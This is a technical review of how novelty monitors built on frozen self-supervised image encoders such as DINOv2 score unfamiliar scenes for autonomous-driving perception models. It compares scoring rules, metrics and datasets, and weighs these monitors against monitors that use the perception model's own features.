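# Scoring unfamiliar driving scenes with frozen self-supervised image features

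## How a monitor measures the novelty of a driving scene

A novelty monitor runs beside a vehicle's perception model, the network whose output the vehicle uses, and warns when all or part of a camera frame is unlike the model's training data. The perception model may be an object detector, which draws boxes around things, or a segmenter, which gives every pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. A segmenter normally assigns one of these classes even to pixels that belong to none of them. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading segmenter of the time labelled as a person with high confidence. Because the network's confidence is not a reliable sign of novelty on its own, many researchers have tried to measure unfamiliarity directly.

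A monitor usually measures novelty by comparing features, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its output. These can be the perception model's own internal activations. Since 2023, a growing body of work has instead used a frozen encoder, a large pre-trained image network that is separate from the perception model and isn't retrained for the driving task. The choice matters because a perception model can handle an unfamiliar frame correctly and misread an ordinary one. Frames unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and frames on which a particular model errs are called out-of-model-scope. A separate encoder might detect problems that the perception model misses, or it might fail to detect errors specific to that model. This section starts with the scoring method, which is much the same for both kinds of feature.

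### From camera to alarm

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, set out the sequence in a plain form. Before the vehicle drives anywhere, an engineer passes the perception model's training images through the encoder. Each image yields an embedding, a vector of several hundred to about 1,500 numbers, and these embeddings form the reference set. On the road, every new frame goes through the same encoder. A scoring rule compares the new embedding with the reference set and returns a novelty score, a number that rises as the embedding lies further from the reference set or in a less dense region of it. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. (Many papers compute a familiarity score, high for ordinary frames. Reversing the sign turns one into the other.)

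Keser and colleagues set the threshold using a few familiar and a few unfamiliar examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use only familiar data and typically choose the value that lets about 95 percent of it pass. This avoids guessing what unfamiliar scenes will look like, but it produces a false alarm on about one ordinary image in twenty. At 17 frames per second, the rate of the camera behind the Cityscapes driving dataset, that is about 50 false alarms a minute on normal roads. They would come in clumps, since neighbouring frames look alike, but the monitor would still be unusable for driving. The 95 percent figure is best read as a convention for comparing methods. A working vehicle would need a threshold that flags fewer ordinary images, or some averaging over time.

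### How DINOv2 learns its features

The most important frozen encoder here is DINOv2, a vision transformer released by Meta (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). It cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector, the class token, to represent the whole image. Each layer then updates every vector with information from all the others. The output is one embedding per patch and one for the whole image.

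The training is self-supervised: it uses images without human labels. In place of labels there are two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the method goes by the name of self-distillation. The software cuts different crops from the same photograph and gives one to the student and another to the teacher. In each copy a small add-on network converts the class token into scores over a large set of learned prototypes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher. The loss is

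$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum p_t \log p_s ,$$

which is small when the student's distribution, computed from its own crop, matches the teacher's. Only the student learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. Since the two crops show different parts of the photograph at different scales, the student can match the teacher only by encoding what the crops have in common, which is mostly the content of the scene. (A network that gave the same output for every image would also match. A centring step on the teacher's scores works against that.)

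Another loss of the same form applies to patches. The software hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's output at the hidden positions from the visible surroundings. This loss makes the patch embeddings useful in their own right. When Oquab and colleagues removed it, accuracy on a segmentation test fell by almost three points, while image-classification accuracy barely changed. They also added a term that pushes each image embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the training batch, which raised their image-retrieval score from 55.6 to 63.9. This improvement is directly relevant to monitoring, because finding the closest familiar image is a retrieval problem.

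The encoder's training set has 142 million images. To build it, Oquab and colleagues searched 1.2 billion unique web pictures for ones that resembled images in a list of curated datasets, some of them driving datasets. They used the 2,975 Cityscapes training images as queries to retrieve a million web pictures, retrieved another million with the older driving dataset KITTI, and added all 1.4 million street-level images from the Mapillary collection. Together these make up about 2.4 percent of the training set. The encoder was therefore trained on street scenes, and its pre-training may well have included snow, cows and overturned lorries. The monitor can still work, because the reference set determines what counts as novel. A snowy street is novel if the perception model's training data had no snow, even if the encoder's did.

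The largest DINOv2 network has 1.1 billion parameters and produces embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Oquab and colleagues trained three smaller versions to imitate it, with embeddings of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers.

Some other encoders in this literature are not self-supervised. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on captioned images to bring each image's embedding close to that of its caption. Grounding DINO is an object detector that finds whatever a phrase describes, and it was trained on boxes and text. Despite its name, it descends from a family of detection networks, not from the self-supervised DINO that preceded DINOv2. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so training on them may lose pixel-level detail. Keser and colleagues test CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO together as vision foundation models, so a good result for that group does not necessarily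 mean that self-supervised features did well.

### One embedding for the frame, or one for each patch

A monitor can use the image embedding to measure whether a frame is unusual, or the patch embeddings to locate the unusual part. A Cityscapes frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, trimmed slightly to fit whole patches, contains 146 by 73 patches, or 10,658 in total. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average obstacle in Lost and Found, a dataset of debris and lost cargo on roads, covers 0.08 percent of the image, which is about nine patches. Because the image embedding summarises the whole frame in one vector, an obstacle that small may have little effect on it.

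*AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the patch version, though for industrial parts rather than roads. The method stores every patch embedding from the reference images in a memory bank, then scores each patch of a new image by its distance to the closest stored patch. Enlarging and smoothing the grid of scores gives a novelty value for every pixel. The image's overall score is the average of the highest one percent of patch scores, a compromise between relying on one extreme patch and diluting a small defect by averaging over all of them.

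Damm and colleagues' compromise of averaging the highest one percent of patch scores would need adjusting for road scenes. One percent of 10,658 patches is 107, so a nine-patch obstacle would make up less than a tenth of the patches averaged, and the rest would be ordinary patches that look slightly odd. Damm and colleagues suggest a statistic closer to the maximum where anomalies are small. The memory bank also grows quickly. The 2,975 Cityscapes training images would fill it with about 32 million vectors unless the engineer thins them out.

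### Distances and densities

Cosine similarity is the simplest comparison. For a new embedding $f$ and a reference embedding $r$,

$$\cos(f, r) = \frac{f \cdot r}{\lVert f \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert} .$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Keser and colleagues average the similarity over all reference images or, to save time, compute it once against the mean reference embedding.

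Average cosine similarity to the reference images can rate an unfamiliar frame as more familiar than one that matches many of them. Suppose half the reference embeddings sit at (1, 0), for city streets, and half at (0, 1), for country roads. A new frame at (1, 0) has the same embedding as half the reference images, yet its average similarity is only 0.5. A frame halfway between the two directions, where there are no reference images, gets 0.71. This happens because the average is always a fixed multiple of the cosine similarity to one vector, the mean of the length-normalised reference embeddings, so it can only describe a reference set that forms a single cluster.

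The k-nearest-neighbour distance avoids this. Sun and colleagues first scale every embedding to length one, writing $z = f / \lVert f \rVert$, then sort the reference embeddings by their distance from the new one and report the distance to the $k$-th in line:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2 .$$

In the toy case with $k = 1$, the city frame now scores 0 and the in-between frame 0.77, which is the right order. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, so ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine similarity gives the same order. A larger $k$ makes the score depend less on a single odd reference image. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the reference set, but it has to store that set and search it for every frame.

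The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored embeddings with a summary: their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far they spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. Its square is

$$D^2(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (z - \mu) .$$

In a two-dimensional reference set with mean zero, variance 4 along the first axis, variance 0.25 along the second, and no correlation, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances, however, are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, well within the usual range, while the second is four standard deviations away, in a direction along which familiar images hardly vary. For a driving monitor, the first axis might be the amount of traffic and the second something nearly constant across the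 training data, such as daylight.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings form one roughly Gaussian cloud (or, in classification, where the method is common, one cloud per class). Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on embeddings from their classifier, and the embeddings failed it. They also warn that inverting the covariance matrix can be numerically unstable. For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, the matrix has about 1.2 million distinct entries, and the Cityscapes training set has only 2,975 images from which to estimate them. In Sun and colleagues' tests on small photographs, with both thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29 percent of unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis score 38 percent. However, the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five unfamiliar datasets and far worse on the other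 two.

Two further methods estimate a full probability density and use the negative logarithm of the density at the new embedding as the novelty score. A Gaussian mixture model describes the reference set with several Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight, so it can represent city streets and country roads as separate clusters. Keser and colleagues choose the number of clouds using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible mapping from the embeddings to a standard Gaussian distribution, where density is easy to compute. Multiplying that density by the factor by which the mapping stretches or squeezes space at that point gives the density of the original embedding. A flow can follow curved and irregular shapes that a handful of Gaussians would miss, but it requires training another network.

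### Two kinds of shift

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a scene can depart from the training data. Semantic shift is the appearance of new kinds of object, such as a sofa on the road, and covariate shift is a change in how familiar objects look, as in fog, at night or in rain. Chan and colleagues separate the two by class definitions, so they do not count a car in a novel colour as an anomaly, but they concede that it is hard to say where a car ends and a van or a rickshaw begins. A plain novelty score is a single number that does not distinguish the two shifts, so a foggy street with nothing odd in it may score higher than a clear street with a tyre in the lane. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the perception model fails in fog.

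### Three measures, one of them with two meanings

Researchers test a monitor on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar items, either whole frames or single pixels, and measure how well its novelty score separates the two groups. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

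Average precision (AP), which some papers report as the closely related area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalous. Blum and colleagues prefer AP to AUROC for pixels because anomalous pixels are so rare. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of anomalous pixels and 5 percent of ordinary ones. By Chan and colleagues' counts, the Lost and Found test images have 0.12 percent anomalous pixels and 15.31 percent ordinary ones that enter the evaluation, so only about 13 percent of the flagged pixels would be anomalous. On RoadAnomaly21, another test set, where 13.83 percent of the pixels are anomalous, the same detector would reach 76 percent precision. Unlike AUROC, AP reflects this difference, so AP scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

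FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of positives, and lower is better. Papers differ on which class is positive. Keser and colleagues, who score whole frames, treat familiar images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar frames the monitor misses when it accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, follow the custom of pixel benchmarks and treat anomalous pixels as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95 percent of anomalous ones.

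For the same scores, FPR95 can differ widely depending on whether familiar or unfamiliar items count as positives. For example, half the unfamiliar items might score above every familiar item, while the other half have the same score distribution as the familiar items. With familiar items as positives, 95 percent of that overlapping half is accepted as familiar, so FPR95 is 47.5 percent. With unfamiliar items as positives, the threshold must be low enough to flag 95 percent of them, which requires flagging 90 percent of the overlapping half. That threshold also flags 90 percent of the familiar items, so FPR95 is 90 percent. AUROC is 0.75 in both cases.

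Pixel measures also give too much weight to large obstacles, so one cow can count for more than dozens of bricks. Chan and colleagues therefore score connected regions as well, so that each obstacle counts once, whatever its size.

### The datasets

The usual reference set is Cityscapes. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded street scenes in 50 cities, mostly German, and finely labelled 5,000 images. The evaluation uses 19 classes. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow, so a monitor built on the Cityscapes training images should give a blizzard a high novelty score.

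For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues placed 37 types of small obstacle in 13 street settings similar to those in Cityscapes and annotated 2,104 frames. The dataset labels children and bicycles as obstacles, which causes some trouble because Cityscapes contains both, and later benchmarks filter those images out. One part of Fishyscapes uses Lost and Found frames that Blum and colleagues filtered this way and relabelled. For another part, they pasted animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes images. Pasting adds variety easily, but a detector may respond to traces of the editing instead of the object, and Blum and colleagues keep the real photographs partly to check for that. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that the established benchmarks leave diverse weather and complicated traffic largely untested.

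RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21 are easy to confuse. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) introduced the original RoadAnomaly, a set of real photographs with annotated anomalies on and around roads. It has only 60 images, so *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left it out of its main experiments. Chan and colleagues removed the poor images, corrected labels and added 68 new photographs to make RoadAnomaly21, which has 100 images. It is one of two datasets in their SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. The other, RoadObstacle21, has 327 images of objects lying on the road ahead, some taken at night or in snow.

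The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC; Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) covers covariate shift. It has 4,006 Swiss images, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each is labelled with the Cityscapes classes and paired with a clear-weather picture of the same scene. The images come from a different camera than those in Cityscapes, so a monitor with a reference set of only Cityscapes images might react to the camera and appear to detect the weather. Keser and colleagues guard against this by adding ACDC's clear-weather images to the reference set.

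The Indian Driving Dataset combines both kinds of shift. In *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) labelled 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. The new classes include auto-rickshaws and animals, and the scenes have muddier road edges, more dust and more worn vehicles throughout. A monitor can use many cues to separate these frames from German ones, again including the camera, and you can't tell from a high score which cue it used.

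## The case for a separate frozen encoder

Driving researchers adopted novelty scoring with a pretrained network from two older lines of work, one on factory inspection and one on general image classification. Both provide good evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar things, but much less evidence about whether it adds anything to a perception model, because neither had a separate perception model to monitor.

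### From factory parts to street scenes

A factory that inspects screws has many pictures of good screws, few of bad ones, and usually no trained model whose features an inspector could use. Researchers therefore turned to networks trained for other purposes. Damm and colleagues trace nearest-neighbour anomaly detection back to at least 2002. PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), helped popularise the version that works on image patches. Like the later AnomalyDINO, it compares patches with a memory bank of faultless examples. PatchCore thins this bank to save time. It takes patch features from the middle layers of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the last layers are biased towards distinguishing ImageNet's classes and suit factory parts less well.

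AnomalyDINO replaced the ImageNet network with DINOv2, so the engineer doesn't have to choose layers. With one defect-free reference image per product, it raised the best AUROC on MVTec-AD, a standard set of industrial photographs, from 93.1 to 96.6 percent. It targeted scratches and similar low-level defects. Damm and colleagues explicitly exclude semantic anomalies, such as a sofa on the road would be.

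In image classification, detectors such as MCM and ZOC had already used CLIP, including its text encoder, to recognise images from unfamiliar classes. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) introduced GROOD, which uses only the images. It leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trains two simple classifiers on its embeddings. One is a linear layer that produces a score for each familiar class, and the other measures the distance to each class's mean embedding. The linear layer did better when the unfamiliar images were new classes in the same style of picture, and the class means did better when the style changed too, so GROOD uses both. For each class, it fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to the pair of scores, assumes a very broad Gaussian for everything unfamiliar, and rejects an image when the ratio of the familiar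 density to the unfamiliar density is too low. The user chooses what share of familiar images the method may reject, and this share is the same for every class.

One test of GROOD used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the familiar data and photographs of places as the unfamiliar data. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, GROOD accepted about 1 percent of unfamiliar ones. The best earlier result in the comparison was 23 percent, from Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score in a trained classifier's own features. GROOD did badly where CLIP's embeddings don't capture the relevant distinction. On a hard test with new variants of aircraft, its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing, while a classifier trained on the familiar aircraft reached 0.82. Toyota Motor Europe supported the work, but the tests used general image collections, not driving scenes.

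Keser and colleagues then applied frozen encoders to whole driving frames. Two other papers worked with image patches. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) adapted GROOD to DINOv2, and *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROWL, which compares each patch with a few stored examples of every familiar class.

The factory methods have had mixed results on roads. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tried eight of them on simulated driving scenes, using several pre-trained networks but not DINOv2. PatchCore separated frames with an anomaly from frames without one at an AUROC of 0.99, but its pixel AP was only 0.02 to 0.09. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this gap to the memory bank, which doesn't record where in the frame a patch came from. The gap could also mean that the frame score responds partly to something other than the anomaly.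 Another method, Dinomaly, trains a decoder to reproduce a frozen encoder's features on normal frames and flags the patches where the decoder fails. It reached a pixel AP of 0.66 with the same small transformer that gave PatchCore 0.02. The frozen features apparently held enough information to locate the objects, but PatchCore's nearest-patch comparison didn't make use of it.

### What training on a few classes leaves out

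Training a segmenter favours features that distinguish its classes and does little to preserve others. Keser and colleagues argue that this leaves networks trained on limited datasets with features too poor to model normal driving. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis score computed on those features had an AUROC of 0.537.

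Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for training data from a single visual domain, such as satellite images. They split an image into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which are the same throughout the training set, such as the look of a satellite picture. A network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the labels therefore keeps none about the domain. Real networks don't discard unneeded information that completely, and the experiments don't directly measure the information lost.

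In a later paper, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, describe the geometry. The covariance of the features splits into two parts,

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}} ,$$

the spread of the class means and the spread of examples around their own class mean. With $C$ classes, the means span at most $C - 1$ dimensions, which would be 18 for the Cityscapes classes. Training shrinks the spread within classes, so the features end up close to that small subspace. If $P$ projects onto it, the squared distance between two feature vectors is

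$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \lVert P(z - z') \rVert^2 + \lVert (I - P)(z - z') \rVert^2 .$$

When the last term is close to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar images, the distance reflects only the differences that matter for classification. But in nearly all of Yang and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar images still had more energy outside the class subspace than familiar ones, so the signal was suppressed but not entirely lost.

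The 2025 experiments also show why the encoder should stay frozen. Averaged over ten single-domain datasets, a nearest-neighbour score in frozen DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 0.9 percent on images from other domains. When fine-tuned on each dataset's classes, the same small DINOv2 network had an FPR95 of 25.4 percent. On new classes within the familiar domain, both networks did poorly, but the frozen one was clearly worse, at 79.7 percent compared with 61.9 percent for the fine-tuned one. A foggy street is like the first test, and an auto-rickshaw among cars is like the second, so these results support freezing the encoder much better for changes of appearance than for new kinds of road user.

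How far the geometry carries over to driving is uncertain because neither paper tests a driving dataset. Cityscapes resembles a single domain, with mostly German cities and no heavy rain or snow. But two of the eight datasets in the 2026 paper, rocks and household waste, avoided severe collapse because the images within each class varied so much. Buildings and vegetation also vary a great deal, so a segmenter may keep more information than the theory suggests.

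A broad encoder may keep the feature that reveals an anomaly along with hundreds of irrelevant ones, and a plain distance counts them all. Li and colleagues measured this problem in ImageNet-trained networks. When they chose the most useful directions using the unfamiliar images, which a monitor on the road would not have, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average.

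### When the model and the monitor fail together

Suppose a crate falls off a lorry, and the segmenter computes almost the same features for it as for the road around it. The segmenter's last layer works from those features, so it labels the crate as road. A monitor that uses the same features also gives the crate a low novelty score, because the reference set contains similar road features. Both errors have the same cause, and a better scoring rule can't help, because inputs with identical features get identical scores under any rule.

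*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse and reports that a suitably regularised feature space can keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Regularising the features requires control over the perception model's training. A frozen encoder is an alternative for those without that control. It wasn't trained to sort pixels into road and 18 other classes, so its embedding of the crate may still record the planks and edges that the segmenter's features lost.

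The benefit depends on how often the monitor and the segmenter fail on the same objects. Suppose the segmenter misses one crate in 100 and the monitor misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, both networks miss one crate in 1,000. If the monitor misses every crate that the segmenter misses, both miss one in 100, the same as with no monitor. A test of the monitor alone would show 90 percent detection in both cases. Safety engineers have long used this reasoning. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) lists diverse redundancy, the use of different algorithms for the same job, among the main ways to make automated driving dependable.

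A second network does not guarantee independence, because both networks receive the same camera image, and darkness or low sun can hide a crate from both. GROOD and PixOOD have no second network, since they classify the input and score its novelty from the same frozen features. If a vehicle used PixOOD's labels as its segmentation, a crate with road-like DINOv2 embeddings could be labelled as road and also fail to trigger the alarm. So although Vojíř and colleagues favour generic features, their systems are not evidence for the shared-cause argument, which requires a perception model and a monitor with different encoders.

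### Closed models and shared monitors

A carmaker may buy its perception model from a supplier and receive only the outputs. Keser, who works for the car-parts supplier Continental, and colleagues note that network architectures in vehicles may be "proprietary or inaccessible". Some of the rival methods they test need the model's intermediate layers, while others need its embeddings or the raw scores from its last layer. A monitor with its own encoder needs only the camera image and a reference set.

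The same monitor can also serve several models. A detector and a segmenter trained on the same images can share one novelty score. If they were trained on different images, each needs its own reference set and threshold, but the vehicle still runs the encoder only once per frame. Engineers can keep the monitor unchanged when they replace the perception model with a new design trained on the same data.

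This is a strong practical argument, but it has one gap. Keser and colleagues build the reference set from the network's training images, and a supplier that hides its network may hide those images too. A carmaker without them would have to use its own recordings instead. Scenes that appear in those recordings but not in the supplier's data would then wrongly count as familiar.

### No examples of anomalies

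Many road-anomaly detectors train on stand-ins for anomalies, such as objects from the general photo collection COCO. Vojíř and colleagues object that this assumes what anomalies look like, which "goes against the definition of the word 'anomaly' itself". Sinhamahapatra and colleagues call it a severe limitation for a system meant to find things unknown at training time. A detector trained on pasted animals might do well on other animals and miss a roll of carpet.

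Frozen-encoder methods need only familiar data, and sometimes very little of it. PROWL builds its references from about 5 to 20 outlined objects per class. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues moved it from roads to railways and open water by changing the list of classes and the examples, with no training on the new domain. (They describe the method as working without labels, but the outlines come from labelled data.)

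Some assumptions about anomalies remain, such as GROOD's broad Gaussian, though that one is weak. Keser and colleagues model only familiar data but set the alarm threshold with a few unfamiliar frames. More importantly, doing without anomalies doesn't require a separate encoder, since Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score also needs none and works in a model's own features. This argument therefore favours the frozen encoder only if the model's own features are too poor to work without anomalies, which depends on what training leaves out.

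### What the position has to show

A test of whether a frozen encoder better separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones should change only the features and keep the scoring rule and reference set fixed. Otherwise, any gain may come from a better density model.

Better separation would still leave the shared-cause argument unproven. For that, the monitor's failures have to differ from the perception model's. The relevant quantity is the last factor in

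$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{model errs}) \times P(\text{monitor silent} \mid \text{model errs}) ,$$

and an AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar frames does not measure it. A monitor with a mediocre AUROC could be the more useful one if it happens to respond to the frames that the model gets wrong.

The alarms also have to coincide with errors. According to *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), a good monitor makes the system safer without reducing its availability (its ability to carry out its task). Raising an alarm for every snowy street that the segmenter labels correctly would reduce availability. Keser and colleagues maintain that their monitor picks out error-prone frames, and they support this by filtering the inputs to three segmenters.

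A close match between novelty scores and the perception model's errors would be a little surprising, because the reference set is the only link between such a monitor and the model. With encoder $F$ and reference images $X_{\text{ref}}$, the novelty score of a frame $x$ depends only on $F(x)$ and $F(X_{\text{ref}})$. If an engineer swaps the segmenter for one that learned badly from the same images, every score stays the same. A model also may not learn to handle every frame in its training set. For example, a segmenter may still fail on a kind of vehicle that appears in only three training images, even though those three images are enough to give a similar frame a low nearest-neighbour score.

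## The case for the perception model's own features

A vehicle needs a warning when its perception model is wrong, whether or not the frame is unusual. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turn this into a definition. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct output, the model's scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\} .$$

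Every input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and the ideal monitor rejects exactly these inputs. The definition doesn't depend on whether an input is novel. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a proxy that researchers adopted because they believed a network has learned whatever its training set contains.

A novelty monitor can interrupt a model that handles an unfamiliar frame correctly, and it can fail to flag an ordinary frame that the model misreads. Guérin and colleagues found both problems in experiments on small photographs, even with a simulated novelty detector that made no mistakes.

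It is also hard to say what counts as unusual. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. There is no obvious step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution, but it is easy to check whether the classifier got a particular photograph right if someone has labelled it.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reach the same definition by considering covariate shift, such as familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Researchers disagreed about whether a detector should reject such images, and Averly and Chao argue that this depends on the classifier. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's classes in other styles, a standard ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) labelled 36.2 percent of the images correctly, while a ResNet-50 trained by the CLIP method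 labelled 60.6 percent correctly. On ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs much like the original ones, the standard network labelled 72.4 percent correctly and the CLIP network 59.5 percent.

On ImageNet-R, the standard network was wrong on 63.8 percent of the images and the CLIP network on 39.4 percent, so on at least 24.4 percent the standard network was wrong and the CLIP network was right. A monitor that gives both networks the same verdict on any of those images must be wrong about one of them. However, the two networks were trained on different data, so they would not normally share a reference set. The argument applies more directly to two models trained on the same images.

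### The same alarms for different models

A frozen encoder gives a frame the same score for any two segmenters trained on the same Cityscapes images, even if they make very different errors, because the score depends only on the frame and the reference set. An engineer can set a different threshold for each segmenter, but the frames are still ranked in the same order, so the threshold only changes how many of them raise an alarm.

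An invented example shows what this can cost. Suppose each model fails on 100 of 1,000 frames, and 40 of those failures are on the same frames. That leaves 60 frames on which only the first model fails and 60 on which only the second does. If the monitor raises 100 alarms, it does best to cover the 40 shared frames, each of which counts as two failures caught, and then any 60 of the others. The total is

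$$2 \times 40 + 60 = 140$$

of the 200 failures. Two monitors that each read one model's own features could raise different alarms, and in principle they could catch all 200. Real monitors of either kind fall well short of these ceilings, so the example shows only what the shared score rules out.

The ceiling applies to the two models together, not to each one. If the monitor's last 60 alarms all fell on the first model's failures, it would be perfect for that model but catch only 40 of the second model's failures. A carmaker that uses only the first model would then be unaffected by the ceiling, but only by luck, because the score contains no information about which model is in the car.

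More alarms also remove the ceiling. With 160 alarms, the monitor could cover every frame on which either model fails, but each model would then have 60 false alarms.

One way to make a frozen-encoder score depend on the model is to remove training examples that the model gets wrong from the encoder's reference set. Guérin and colleagues recommend this for monitors in general, because a monitor shouldn't learn to accept known errors. Two models with different training errors would then get different scores. The effect may be small, since the ResNet-34 in Guérin and colleagues' tests misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. There is probably more to remove with a segmenter, because an engineer can drop individual patches that it mislabels instead of whole images.

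### How many failures two models share

The loss shrinks as the two models' failures overlap more. If each model has $n$ failures and $s$ of them are shared, a common set of $n$ alarms can catch at most $n + s$ of the $2n$ failures. That is half of them with no overlap and all of them with complete overlap.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the overlap between image classifiers that performed the same task. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights, and even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. In the invented example the correlation is

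$$\frac{0.04 - 0.1^2}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.33 .$$

At 0.60, with the same failure rates, the models would share 64 failures instead of 40, and 100 common alarms could catch 164 of the 200, cutting the loss from 30 percent to 18 percent. Gottschalk and colleagues used small academic datasets such as handwritten characters, so the figure for driving models could be quite different. They were concerned with redundancy, which shared errors reduce, but shared errors help a monitor that serves several models.

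A segmenter with no class for sofas mislabels every sofa, and so does every other segmenter with the same list of classes. The same-alarms argument therefore doesn't apply to semantic shift, meaning new kinds of object, at least if all errors count equally. They don't count equally for a passenger, because the vehicle will probably brake if the segmenter labels the sofa as a car, but may not if it labels the sofa as road. The argument matters most for fog, darkness and ordinary streets, where one model can be right and another wrong.

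### Whether the features reveal the failure

A score specific to the model is useful only if it rises when the model fails. It plausibly would, because a segmenter's last layer converts features into labels using a rule fitted to the features of the training images. If a new frame's features are far from all of those, the rule is untested on them. That distance is then a reason to distrust this particular segmenter, regardless of how another encoder represents the frame.

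The reasoning fails when a wrong answer comes with ordinary features, as with the crate whose features match those of the road. It would fail in the same way for a cyclist whose features fall among those of pedestrians. Li and colleagues criticise feature-based detectors for testing whether the model's representation is atypical, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. For catching errors, an atypical representation may be the better thing to look for, which weakens the criticism. But their evidence of overlap still counts. They trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet networks using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no monitor on the road has. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets.

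In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier, Guérin and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of monitor on an aircraft's runway detector. They call a monitor an OOD monitor if it uses only the input, and an out-of-model-scope monitor if it uses the model's features or outputs. Their input-only monitor was much cruder than a frozen encoder. It measured brightness, saturation, entropy and edge density, and rejected images with extreme values. The other monitor took features from the detector's last layer before the output, recorded their range in correct detections, and rejected anything outside that range.

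The detector erred on 20.2 percent of 2,212 ordinary test images. The input-only monitor and the monitor on the detector's features caught almost the same number of errors, about 4 percent of all images each. But the input-only monitor also rejected more images that the detector had handled correctly, 15.0 percent of all images compared with 6.6 percent for the feature monitor. As a result, 38 percent of the feature monitor's alarms were justified, compared with 21 percent of the input-only monitor's. Rejecting images at random would do hardly worse than the input-only monitor, since about 20 percent of those alarms would be justified.

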